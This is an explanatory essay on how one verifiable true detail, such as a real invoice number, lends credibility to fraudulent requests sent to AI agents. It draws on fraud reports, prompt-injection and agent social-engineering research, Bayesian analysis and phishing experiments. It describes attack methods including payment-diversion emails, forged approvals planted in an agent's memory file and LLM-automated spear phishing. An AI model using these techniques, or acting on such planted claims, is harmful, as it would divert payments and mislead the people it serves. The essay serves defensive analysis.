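# How a single verifiable true detail makes fabricated claims persuasive to AI agents

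## What is a false claim anchored by a true detail?

A false claim anchored by a true detail is a deception that pairs a fact the target can check and will find correct with a falsehood the deceiver hopes the target will accept along with it. People have long been the usual victims, but the technique now matters for AI agents too. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that reads outside material and acts through tools such as email, search or payments.

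Suppose a thief posing as a regular supplier emails an agent that handles a company's invoices. The thief quotes invoice number 4471 and asks the agent to change the supplier's bank details before the company pays. The new account belongs to the thief. The agent checks the company's ledger and finds invoice 4471 listed under that supplier and still unpaid.

The invoice number is the *anchor detail*, the true, checkable fact that accompanies a claim and makes it more credible. The *target claim* is what the deceiver wants the agent to believe or act on, here that the supplier has changed banks. Both concern the same supplier and payment, so they read as one story, but the invoice number can be correct whether or not the supplier has changed banks.

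The fraud is common. British police describe it in Report Fraud's *Mandate fraud*, which also calls it payment diversion fraud. Report Fraud says criminals send fake invoices to make the request more believable, whereas Pat Lordan, a chief superintendent in the Irish police, explained in The Irish Times' *How to spot the invoice scam* that the invoices are genuine, the customer does owe the money, and only the payment destination is wrong. The example here follows Lordan's version. In 2015 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) was already describing fraudsters who could accurately identify the people and procedures behind a company's wire transfers. IC3 classes such cases as business email compromise, which its *Business Email Compromise* (2024) defines as a scam on businesses and individuals who carry out legitimate transfers of funds. IC3 counted $3 billion in losses from that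 whole category in 2025.

Companies have started to give AI agents work that accounts clerks used to do. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) reports a warning that a firm which gives an AI system access to email, procurement and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity. Consumers may also start to use agents for payments. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites Visa and Mastercard programmes that aim to let agents pay on a user's behalf.

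### How outside text reaches an agent

There is no standard definition of an AI agent, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) acknowledges. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) offers a working definition: software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings.

A stranger's words reach the model through the loop. The model starts with the company's standing instructions and a task, such as processing the morning's mail. It produces a request to use the email tool. Ordinary program code runs the tool and appends the result to the model's context, the running text the model uses to produce its next step. That step might be a ledger lookup, whose result is also added to the context, and the one after might be a change to the supplier's record. By then the thief's email is in the same text as the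 company's instructions, and it affects everything the agent does afterwards.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) separates tools that retrieve information from tools that have effects outside the agent. It classes an email reader as an untrusted retrieval tool because third parties write the emails and attachments. The company's ledger would count as trusted, provided the company fully controls it. So in principle, a designer can separate trusted from untrusted tools quite easily.

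Data and instructions are harder to keep apart inside a language model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model only ever predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, with no inherent distinction between the two. Developers try to add one. For instance, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" that gives each instruction an authority level and covers sources such as OpenAI itself, developers and users, but a supplier is none of these.

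Ranking instructions by source works only if the model can identify where a passage came from, and the surrounding software may not provide that information. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of four related open-source systems that connect language models to chat channels and tools. None gave the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of the user's permissions. One put a first name before each message but did not verify it. Once a message passed the entrance check, the model received it as plain text and could not distinguish a user's request from one inside a document it had read.

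### Terms for the deception

*Social engineering* means deceiving someone into acting against their interest, instead of breaking a technical system. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes narrow definitions about tricking a person into revealing a password and a broader one that covers fraud committed by winning someone's confidence.

He and colleagues adapt the idea to agents. In their definition, an attacker talks to the agent over several turns, only through message channels outside the user's device, and cannot alter the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) or plant text in the output of its tools. The attacker has partial knowledge *K* of the user, where *K* ⊆ *U* and *U* is the set of facts about that user. The attacker wants the agent to make, by its own decision, tool calls that lose money or leak sensitive information,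 and the attack succeeds if and only if at least one of these happens. Anchor details come from *K*, which is small for a thief who has seen one real invoice and much larger for one who has been reading the supplier's mail for a month.

A *pretext* is the invented situation that makes a deceptive request seem normal. IEEE's *Social Engineering (security)* gives the examples of posing as an IT support technician or an auditor. In the invoice email, the pretext is the supplier's move to a new bank. The deceiver makes up the pretext and attaches it to the anchor detail, which is real. The nearest established term for this practice is probably spear phishing, which IEEE describes as deceptive email aimed at particular people, with personal information added to make it plausible.

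*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in material an agent reads, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the system to approve it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classifies prompt injection as a form of social engineering specific to conversational AI, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real cases increasingly resemble social engineering.

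An attacker can also deceive an agent without giving it instructions. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes an airline-ticket seller who promises to refund most of the price after three days. The offer appears to be only information, and it does harm only if the seller is lying. The invoice email falls between this example and the doctored CV. It contains a request that honest suppliers also make, but the harm comes from a false statement about who owns an account. A filter that looks for planted commands might miss it.

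*Forged authority* is a false claim to a role, approval or institutional standing. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) gives the plainest cases, in which a user claims to be the administrator or to have permission, and the model must decide how to interpret a claim it may be unable to verify. The false claim can also be in a file. In one scenario in *AGATE* (2026), an agent may process two refunds if a standing authorization exists, and otherwise has to ask for confirmation. An attacker who controls the agent's memory file writes in it that the user approved those refunds indefinitely, but that note does not authorize them. The invoice thief also forges authority by posing as the supplier to say where its money should go, and the anchor detail is the only part of the email that the thief did not have to forge.

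### True, specific, relevant and checked

The phrase "the details were right" combines four separate properties, and a statement in a deceptive email can have any mixture of them. Suppose the thief's message also contains the correct name of the supplier's finance director, a remark that the supplier has many customers, and a story about an old account that closed on 3 March after an audit.

| Statement in the email | True? | Specific? | Relevant to the new account? | Checked by the agent? |
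|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice 4471 is unpaid | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes, in the ledger |
| The finance director's name | Yes | Yes | Barely | No |
| The supplier has many customers | Yes | No | No | No |
| The old account closed on 3 March after an audit | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A statement is *specific* if it is narrow, with a detail such as a date, number or name, and such details can be invented. Schlichtkrull notes that true and false claims generally cannot be told apart by their surface form, and specificity is part of that form. The false claim about the closure on 3 March sounds more precise than the remark about customers.

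A detail is *relevant* to the target claim if it would turn up more often when the claim is true than when it is false (a comparison that a likelihood ratio quantifies). The invoice number is barely relevant, because a supplier that really had changed banks would quote it, and so would a thief who had read the correspondence. The National Crime Agency's *Invoice Fraud*, a British leaflet for businesses, lists intercepted email among the criminals' methods. The number does rule out a stranger who sends the same message to thousands of firms, so the table entry is "barely" rather than "no".

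The same leaflet lists reference numbers that don't match earlier invoices as a warning sign. This is sound advice, but it could lead readers to treat a matching number as a good reason to go ahead, which is a mistake because a more capable thief will have the right number.

*Checked* means that the agent has compared the detail with a record the sender does not control. A statement can be true without being checked. The director's name is correct, but the agent's only source for it is the email. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, makes the same point about a venue's stated capacity, which may be right even though the record needed to verify it is missing. A check also covers only what the agent looked up. The agent confirmed a debt in the ledger, but if it notes that it has "verified the email", it is treating three statements it never examined as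 checked.

### Three questions about any such message

Boots proposes keeping three questions apart. The first is who is communicating, which is a matter of *authentication*. The second is what evidence supports the claims, which *provenance*, the record of where a piece of information came from, often helps to settle. The third is whether the user has actually permitted the requested act, which is a matter of *authorization*, or what a person or program is allowed to do or request.

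The invoice number answers none of them.

Knowing the number does not prove that the sender is the supplier, because the company's own staff also know it, as does anyone who has been inside either firm's mailbox. The National Crime Agency advises calling the supplier on a phone number the company has used before. Calling a phone number given in the suspicious email would not work, because the thief would answer.

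The number also doesn't support the claim about the account. The ledger entry records what the company owes and to whom, and it would be the same whether or not the supplier had moved its money. The company would need evidence of the move itself, such as confirmation from the supplier through contact details already on file.

Permission depends on the company's rules about who may alter a supplier's record. Some firms may let an agent do it alone, while others will want a second person to approve the change, much as the National Crime Agency recommends consulting a colleague before authorizing high-value payments. Where a second person must approve, even a real supplier who truthfully reports a new account cannot give the agent permission to make the change.

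That last case shows why a good answer to one question doesn't settle the others. Boots describes an agent that prepares an event brief with help from another service. The service may be who it claims to be, and the agent did agree to work with it, but the organization authorized only a draft, so publication still needs separate approval. Siu and colleagues built a family of test scenarios that separate the first question from the third. In these, a document from a verified colleague contains a request, and the list of actions open to the current user either includes the requested action or omits it. The colleague is equally trustworthy in both versions, so whether the agent should act depends only on the list.

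### Overweighting or a reasonable response

The central question is whether agents give anchor details more weight than they deserve. *Overweighting* means changing a belief more than the evidence warrants. An agent's "belief" can mean what it goes on to assert or do, without implying anything about an inner life. Boots likewise studies responses to such cues without assuming that agents feel trust or duty. The opposite of overweighting is *calibrated trust*, rather than suspicion of everything. Calibrated trust matches how often such sources and claims turn out to be sound, and it takes the stakes into account.

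An agent can arguably trust the sender somewhat more because the correct number rules out the laziest frauds. Suppliers do change banks, and an agent that refused every request to change bank details would leave honest firms unpaid. Schlichtkrull even calls persuadability a feature, since an agent that looks things up is useless unless what it finds can change what it does. The difficulty is identifying what should not persuade it.

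A single bad outcome cannot show whether an agent gave a true detail too much weight. Suppose the agent finds invoice 4471 and changes the bank details. It may have treated the invoice number as stronger evidence than it was. But it may have been ready to make the change for anyone who asked, in which case the number had no effect and the fault lies in how the agent handles permission. Or the software around the agent may have removed whatever would have identified the sender. To separate these possibilities, a researcher has to send the same request with and without the correct detail, hold everything else fixed, and check whether any difference in the agent's behaviour is larger than the detail can justify.

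## How much should one verified detail raise belief?

How much a correct detail should raise an agent's belief that a sender is genuine depends on how often genuine senders and impostors each get that detail right. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief from evidence, combines the two rates. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19.

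odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is P(*E* | *H*) ÷ P(*E* | not *H*), the probability of seeing evidence *E* if hypothesis *H* is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if *H* is false. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) treats this ratio as a measure of how informative the evidence is. Evidence should raise belief in *H* if the ratio is above 1 and lower it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence should not change belief, even if it is true and the agent has checked it.

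### The invoice number in figures

Suppose that only 5% of emailed requests claiming to come from a supplier are genuine, and that one of them correctly quotes invoice number 4471. (All the rates in this example are invented.) If genuine senders quote the number correctly 90% of the time and impostors do so 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 30 = 3. The odds that the email is genuine rise from 1:19 to 3:19, so belief should rise from 5% to 13.6%.

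Counting emails gives the same answer. Of 1,000 emailed requests, 50 are genuine, and 45 of those quote the right number. The other 950 come from impostors, and 285 of those also quote it. So of the 330 requests whose number matches the ledger, about six in seven come from impostors.

If only 1% of impostors could quote the number, the ratio would be 90 and belief would rise to 82.6%. The agent would do the same lookup and find the same entry. Only the share of impostors who know the number would differ, and the ledger doesn't record that share.

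| Genuine senders who get it right | Impostors who get it right | Likelihood ratio if right | Belief if right | Belief if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 82.6% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 13.6% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 5.5% | 0.5% |

The last row covers a detail that almost anyone can look up, such as the supplier's registered name. About 90% of all senders get it right, so a correct name raises belief only from 5% to 5.5% and gives the agent little reason to go ahead. A wrong name is a useful warning because it has a ratio of 1% ÷ 10% = 0.1, which cuts belief tenfold, to 0.5%.

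The prior matters as much as the ratio. At a firm where 95% of requests to change bank details are genuine, the ratio of 3 would raise belief from 95% to 98.3%. An agent could be very confident after checking the invoice number, but nearly all of that confidence would come from the high share of genuine requests.

We can also use these figures to measure how much an agent overweights a detail. Suppose an agent confirms a detail with a likelihood ratio of 3, and its belief rises from 5% to 50%. Its odds have risen from 1:19 to 1:1, so it has treated the detail as if the ratio were 19.

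In practice, nobody knows exactly how many impostors have the number, which complicates any such measurement. An agent might also doubt a rate that a researcher gives it. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that a reasoner who does not fully trust the stated information can follow Bayes' rule and still depart from the textbook response. A weak response to a supposedly strong detail therefore doesn't prove that the agent reasoned badly.

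### Several details from one sender

The ratios of two details multiply only if the details are independent among both genuine senders and impostors. Two such details with a ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of 9 and raise belief from 5% to 32.1%. In fraud, though, details usually aren't independent. A thief who has read the supplier's mail knows the invoice number, the finance director's name and the date of the last payment. If every sender who knows the number also knows the name, whether genuine or an impostor, the name adds nothing and belief stays at 13.6%.

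The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, defend a version of the idea that a story is more likely to be true when its parts fit together. Their version applies to reports from independent sources, each better than a coin flip. Sources are independent if what each reports about one item is not affected by the other items or by what other sources report. Two witnesses who separately place a body in the same few streets meet that condition, at least roughly, but eight statements in one email don't, because one person wrote them all to fit. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, summarizes proofs that, even when reports are independent, their fit cannot raise the probability of a claim at all under certain probabilistic conditions.

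### Who chooses what to check

So far we have treated the detail the agent looks up as fixed, but a deceiver chooses which details to include in the message and will pick ones that check out.

Suppose ten facts about the supplier would each impress the agent, and an impostor has a 30% chance of knowing each one, independently of the rest. If the agent asks for one particular fact, the ratio is 3 as before. If it accepts whichever fact the sender offers, an impostor needs to know only one of the ten, and 97% of impostors will. Practically all genuine senders can offer one too, so the ratio falls to about 1.03 and belief moves from 5% to 5.1%. The agent has still verified a true and specific fact, but this shows only that the sender could find one to mention, as nearly any sender could.

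Suppose a deceptive email makes eight checkable claims, two of them false. If the sender steers the agent to check only the invoice number, which is true, the agent won't find a falsehood. If the agent checks one claim at random, it has a 25% chance of picking a false one. If it checks three different claims at random, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false claim, because the chance that all three are true is 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or about 36%.

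Passing such checks should also raise belief. If honest emails contained no false claims, passing three random checks would have a ratio of 2.8 and raise belief from 5% to 12.8%. That is nearly as large an increase as the one from the invoice number in the first example, even if the sender knows every other fact about the supplier. Honest emails do contain mistakes, so the real ratio would be somewhat lower.

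Random checks still miss many false claims. An agent that knows which claim would cause harm if false should check that one, which in the invoice email is the claim about the new account. Random selection is most useful when the agent can't tell which claims matter, or when the sender could otherwise predict which ones it would check.

Banning false statements would not fully solve the problem. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) models a sender that can make only verifiable statements about the world but chooses which one to make. If the receiver has a finite number of possible actions, as an agent does when it can only pay or refuse, the sender does not have to reveal everything it knows.

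### Glazer and Rubinstein's listener with one check

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out how well a listener can do with a single check. A speaker knows two facts and wants the listener to accept a request whatever those facts are. The listener wants to accept only if the facts justify it, and can verify at most one of them. The listener's rule sets out which fact to check after each possible message from the speaker and how to respond to the result. The best rule produces the fewest wrong decisions, counting both wrongful refusals and wrongful acceptances.

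Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of an employer who wants to hire a worker only if the worker did well in both of two previous jobs, but who has time to interview only one former employer. Suppose three applicants claim to have done well in both jobs. Ana did, but Ben did well only in the first and Carla only in the second. If the employer rejects everyone who makes this claim, Ana is wrongly rejected. If the employer always calls the first firm, Ben is wrongly hired, and always calling the second gets Carla wrongly hired. If a coin toss decides which firm to call, Ben and Carla each have a 50% chance of being hired. Under any rule, the three applicants' probabilities of a wrong decision add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the *L-principle*.

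They also prove a result that comes close to explaining why a speaker would use an anchor detail. Under the optimal rule they construct, a speaker with an unjustified request can do no better than send a message that is true on one of the two aspects. A message false on both would fail whichever aspect the listener checked.

However, the listener's best rule errs in at most a third of cases. Let δ be the share of speakers whose requests are justified. A listener who refuses everybody is wrong in a share δ of cases. A listener who checks one aspect at random, and accepts if the speaker's statement about it is true, is wrong in at most (1 − δ)/2 of cases, because an unjustified speaker is accepted at most half the time. The smaller of these figures is never more than 1/3, but that bound is a poor guarantee for an agent that makes payments.

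The L-principle is more helpful when some kinds of speaker are rarer than others. Suppose the agent should change the bank details only if the invoice is real and the new account belongs to the supplier, but it can check only one of these. It will be wrong about some kind of sender, but it can choose which kind. If it always checks the invoice, it will be wrong about the ordinary thief, who has a real invoice and a false account. If it always checks the account, it will be wrong only about a sender who invents an invoice and then gives the supplier's true account. Such senders must be very rare, since a thief who did this would be sending the money to someone else, so the agent should check the account.

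Letting the speaker choose the evidence can reduce the listener's errors. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, each aspect is a score between 0 and 1, with all combinations equally likely, and the listener should accept if the scores add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker and checks the first score, accepting if it is at least 1/2, is wrong 1/4 of the time. Checking a score at random does no better. But if the speaker chooses which score to show, and the listener accepts only a score of at least 2/3, the error falls to 1/6, the lowest any rule can achieve.

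This works because a high score on either aspect is real evidence that the total is high, and because the listener demands a higher score to allow for the speaker's choice of which one to show. The invoice number fails the first condition, since even a perfect match is no evidence about the account. When one aspect is useless by itself, checking at random can be the best option. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, a judge should release a suspect only if two witnesses contradict each other, but can investigate only one of them. If each witness could have given any of three accounts, with all pairs equally likely, a random check gives the wrong verdict 1/6 of the time, compared with 2/9 for the best rule without randomness.

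Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication With Minimal Verification*, reach a more hopeful result in a related model. Their receiver can also verify only one dimension of what the sender knows, but in many cases can learn everything by choosing that dimension at random. Full learning is possible when looking better on one dimension is worth less to a sender who already looks good on the others, and impossible when it is worth strictly more. The invoice thief seems closer to the impossible case, because a convincing invoice earns the thief nothing unless the agent also believes the account.

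Senders may also adapt to how much their claims are checked. In the model in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), a speaker addressing the public releases less informative statements when verification is easier. This result depends on the model's setting, but it is a reason not to judge how well an agent is protected by how many checks it runs.

### When one confirmed statement supports another

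People often trust a source more after it gets something right, and they can be correct to do so. Bovens and Hartmann analyse this for scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, a reliable instrument always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives a positive report with a fixed probability *a* whatever the truth is. The user doesn't know which kind they have. Their example is a technique for dating archaeological finds. Researchers try it on objects with dates chiselled into them, and if the results match, they have more reason to trust it on an undated object.

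Suppose a source has a 50% chance of being reliable, and it reports a claim that also starts at 50%. If *a* is 0.5, the report alone raises belief in the claim to 75%, and belief rises to 90% if the source has also been right about two known facts. If *a* is 0.9, even an unreliable source would probably have got those two facts right, so they raise belief in the claim only from 68% to 70%.

A thief's email doesn't fit the model well. Bovens and Hartmann give each instrument a single reliability that covers all its reports, whereas the thief deliberately tells the truth about the invoice and lies about the account. They acknowledge that they would need to relax their independence assumptions for an instrument that accurately measures the wrong thing. The thief's email is rather like such an instrument, because its details are good evidence of what was in somebody's mailbox, but the agent wants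 to know about a bank account.

Suppose a clerk has typed 200 suppliers' account numbers into a spreadsheet. An agent checks ten random lines against signed letters from the suppliers and finds all ten correct. If a fifth of the lines in the spreadsheet were wrong, all ten would be correct only about 10% of the time. The agent has good reason to trust the other 190 lines, because the same person typed them in the same way and didn't know which lines the agent would check. Neither condition holds for the invoice email. The thief copied the invoice number from a real document, made up the claim about the account, and could guess that the agent would look in the ledger.

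How much a match should raise belief also depends on the record the detail is checked against. Bovens and Hartmann found that a match can even reduce confidence when the second instrument is probably unreliable and the two agree on something implausible. For an agent, a match with a file that outsiders can edit might be a bad sign. Checking can also become circular. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes this problem in people who learn from a restricted body of testimony, where the testimony and their trust in its source support each other. An agent would make the same mistake if it confirmed the new account on a website that the email linked to.

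### How trust in the source limits a claim

Hahn and colleagues build the source into the likelihood ratio. The probability of receiving a report, if the claim is true, is

P(report | *H*) = P(report | *H*, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | *H*, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

and the same formula with "not *H*" gives the other half of the ratio. Content and source therefore multiply, and doubts about the source put a ceiling on what any content can achieve. Suppose a claim starts at 50% and the source has a 60% chance of being reliable and otherwise answers by coin flip. Then its word cannot raise belief in the claim above 80%, no matter how decisive the evidence it reports. The story in the thief's email about an account that closed on 3 March after an audit is subject to such a ceiling. Extra dates and names in the story don't raise it unless they are also evidence about who sent the email.

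People seem to combine content and source in roughly this way. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 school students how convincing they found the argument that a drug was safe because either one or fifty experiments had found no side effects. The argument came from either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Fifty experiments reported in *Science* were more convincing than the separate effects of strong evidence and a good source would predict when added together.

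Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether a source's first claim changes how convincing people find its next one. Their 416 participants read, for example, that a nurse had recommended either drinking plenty of fluids (expected) or taking valium (unexpected) for a bad cough. They then rated how convincing the same nurse was about an unrelated new medicine, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings were 0.64 points higher after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. Compared with no first claim, an expected claim added only 0.09 points, too little to distinguish from zero. An unexpected claim lowered ratings by 0.56 points, although the analysis was inconclusive about whether that effect was real. This looks like the asymmetry of easy details, since a sensible first claim barely raised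 the nurse's credibility.

The participants never found out whether the first claim was true, so they judged the nurse by how well the claim matched what they already believed. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) distinguishes this kind of trust from trust based on known outcomes. Judging by fit is often reasonable when nothing better is available. But an agent that trusts an email because it sounds like the supplier's earlier ones has not verified anything, and a thief with access to those emails can copy their style.

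### What a genuine sender leaves open

Even the ratio of 90 shows only that the email probably comes from the supplier. Before changing the bank details, the agent also needs to know whether the new ones are correct, and a genuine sender can get them wrong. A clerk at the supplier might paste in an old account number, or pass on one that a thief gave them. If that happens in 2% of genuine requests, and impostors always give a false account, an agent that is 82.6% confident in the sender should be about 81% confident in the account. The gap would be wider if the supplier's staff were easier to deceive.

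How confident the agent needs to be before it acts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. But if the company requires a second person's approval, the agent still needs that approval even when it is 99.9% confident in both the sender and the account.

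## Why do true details make false stories persuasive to people?

A correct detail is good evidence only if impostors would struggle to supply it. People who read an email or hear a witness rarely know how hard that would be, so they guess, and in several well-known frauds they guessed wrong. Some also treat a detail as evidence of something it has little to do with, such as how well a witness remembers faces. True or vivid details made a large difference in some experiments and none in others, so the evidence that they persuade people is less consistent than the idea's popularity suggests.

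### A true claim before a false one

*The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability* (Barchetti, Neybert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a false claim is more believable when it follows a true one. The researchers first had 383 undergraduates rate 61 statements about sustainability and genetically modified crops, and kept those that both liberals and conservatives correctly judged true or false. They then joined pairs of statements with the word "therefore" to make short social media posts. One post began with the true statement that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses and concluded with the false statement that sustainability is about choosing the environment over people. Other participants read the same two statements in reverse order, two true statements, or two false ones.

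In the first experiment, 287 people recruited online each read one post and rated how truthful and honest it was on a seven-point scale. Posts with a true opening and a false conclusion averaged 5.0, while posts with a false opening and a true conclusion averaged 4.1. Posts with two true statements averaged 5.3, which was not significantly higher than 5.0, so a false conclusion lowered ratings very little when the opening was true.

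The second experiment used statements about genetically modified crops and 425 new participants, who also rated how profound they found grammatical but meaningless sentences made of buzzwords. The order of the statements mattered only to people who gave these sentences low ratings.

| Opening, then conclusion | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, low scorers | Experiment 2, middle scorers | Experiment 2, high scorers |
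|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | 5.3 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| True, false | 5.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| False, true | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| False, false | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Barchetti and colleagues had predicted this difference. They reasoned that a reader who never evaluates the opening has no reason to trust or distrust what follows, while a more careful reader judges the opening and then keeps that judgement. If this is right, the people at risk are those who start assessing a text but stop too early.

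They propose that a true opening makes the writer seem credible and the reader more inclined to agree, and that both effects carry over to the next statement. A false opening would do the reverse. They did not test this explanation.

The results also don't fully support the paper's conclusion that people believe a false claim more when it follows a true one. Participants rated each post as a whole, so we don't know how much they believed the false half. Someone who judged each post by its first sentence alone would have produced the same pattern. No one rated a false statement by itself either, so it's hard to tell whether a true opening raises belief or a false one lowers it. Collins and colleagues' experiment with the nurse's advice gives some support to the second possibility, because a sensible first claim hardly helped the nurse. The second experiment also had 425 participants, but its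 table of results gives the same group sizes as the first experiment's, which add up to only 287.

Barchetti and colleagues then showed participants the same post with a correction attached and asked them to rate the original again. In the first experiment, the correction lowered ratings by 0.4 to 0.8 points, but posts with a true opening still scored well above the rest.

These posts opened with statements that most readers could recognize as true from general knowledge. Nobody looked anything up, and each post's writer had chosen which statement readers would judge first.

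### Trivial details in testimony

Jurors often have to judge details they can't check. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes two experiments that he published with Elizabeth Loftus in 1989. In the second, college students read a summary of a criminal case in which the prosecution's witness identified the defendant as the culprit and the defence's witness said it was someone else. In one version, the defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped "a few store items". In the other, she recalled that the culprit had dropped a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi.

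When the prosecution witness admitted that she couldn't remember the items, 47% of students voted to convict if the defence witness was vague, but only 6% did if the defence witness named the sweets and the drink. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the extra detail made no statistically significant difference. The students seem to have compared the two witnesses' memories. Those who read the detailed version also thought the defence witness had a better memory for the culprit's face.

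That inference is understandable, since a witness who noticed the brand of drink was presumably paying attention, but a witness looking at the shopping is not looking at the face. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe, who found that people who correctly identified a culprit were less accurate about peripheral details. If this holds generally, a trivial detail has a likelihood ratio below 1 as evidence of a correct identification, and jurors should trust the detailed witness slightly less, but the students trusted that witness much more.

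Bell and Jones (1994) ran four studies of whether minor details make a speaker seem more honest, and found no statistically significant effect in any of them. This does not directly contradict the courtroom result, because the students in that study were judging memory rather than honesty, but it does count against the broader idea that details make any speaker more persuasive. In the first of the 1989 experiments, however, even details unrelated to the crime, about items a customer had dropped beforehand, could influence verdicts. I think this evidence shows only that trivial details sometimes persuade, most clearly when they give an audience a reason to prefer one speaker to another.

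The students never learned whether the detail about the Diet Pepsi was true. It was specific, but a liar could have invented it. The closest thing to a check was a question to the other witness, and the questioner chose which memory to test.

### More detail, less probability

Adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable. If *A* and *B* are two claims, then P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*), because *A* is true in every case where both are true. People who judge the combination more likely than one of its parts commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

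Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

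Professional forecasters made a similar mistake in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by giving a reason for it, but it also added a second event that had to happen.

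The thief's email in the invoice example contains a story of this kind. "We have changed banks" is more probable than "we have changed banks because our old account closed on 3 March after an audit", although the second may sound more convincing. The rule applies to the claims themselves, but being told a detailed story can still be evidence. A reason would be a good sign if honest suppliers usually gave one and thieves usually didn't, but thieves can easily make one up.

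Psychologists disagree about how much of the fallacy comes from bad reasoning. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, among others, argue that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which would make their answers more sensible. The wording of the question also affects how often people commit the fallacy. In a Tversky and Kahneman problem about a health survey, 65% of participants committed it when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. Researchers have since looked for the same fallacy in language models.

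### Personal details in phishing emails

Phishing messages impersonate someone trustworthy to obtain money, passwords or other information. Field experiments with these messages have an advantage over questionnaires because researchers can see what people do when they don't know a particular message is a test.

In 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues collected lists of friends from social networking sites and used them to target students at Indiana University (*Social Phishing*, 2007). Each student received an email that appeared to come from a real friend and linked to a site that asked for the student's university password, though the site was visibly outside the university. Of these students, 72% entered a valid password, compared with 16% of a control group that received the same message from an invented stranger with a university address.

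The friendship was real, but the friend had not sent the email. Recipients could confirm the friendship from memory, but that was little evidence of who had sent the email, because anyone could read the friend lists and forge a sender's address. Many of the students didn't know that either was possible. After the researchers revealed the experiment, many participants insisted on the project's blog that somebody must have broken into their email accounts, because they could think of no other explanation. In Bayesian terms, they had greatly underestimated how many impostors could get the detail right.

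Some of the gap may still reflect reasonable behaviour, since most emails from a friend's address really are from the friend. But the students also overlooked signs that something was wrong. In a further test, a coding error produced emails that carried another person's name but appeared to come from the recipient. The attack still succeeded with 139 of 260 people (53%). Jagatic and colleagues selected the supposed senders differently for this test, so the 53% is not directly comparable with the 72%.

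Including the recipient's own name had much less effect in an experiment on a large auction site. For *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz sent members a question that appeared to come from another user, such as whether the seller could ship overnight. Some versions greeted the recipient by real name and username, and others used neither. The site told members that a message containing their registered name was genuine, but leaving the name out did not significantly change how many people logged in and replied.

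People apparently ignored the detail that the site had taught them to check, so a correct detail does not always make a message more persuasive. The comparison was limited, though, because both versions contained a genuine link. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz also tried suspicious-looking links, and about 11% of people still logged in through one of them, but none of these links appeared in a message that lacked the name. The name might have mattered more when recipients had another reason to be wary.

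Language models have made personal details much easier to gather and use. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 university employees during their employer's phishing training. Software searched the web for each person's email address, had a language model summarize the results, and wrote a message based on the summary. About 10% of people who received these messages clicked the link, compared with about 4% for generic messages. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, a smaller study with 101 participants, found a wider gap, with click rates of 12% for arbitrary phishing emails and 54% for fully automated targeted ones.

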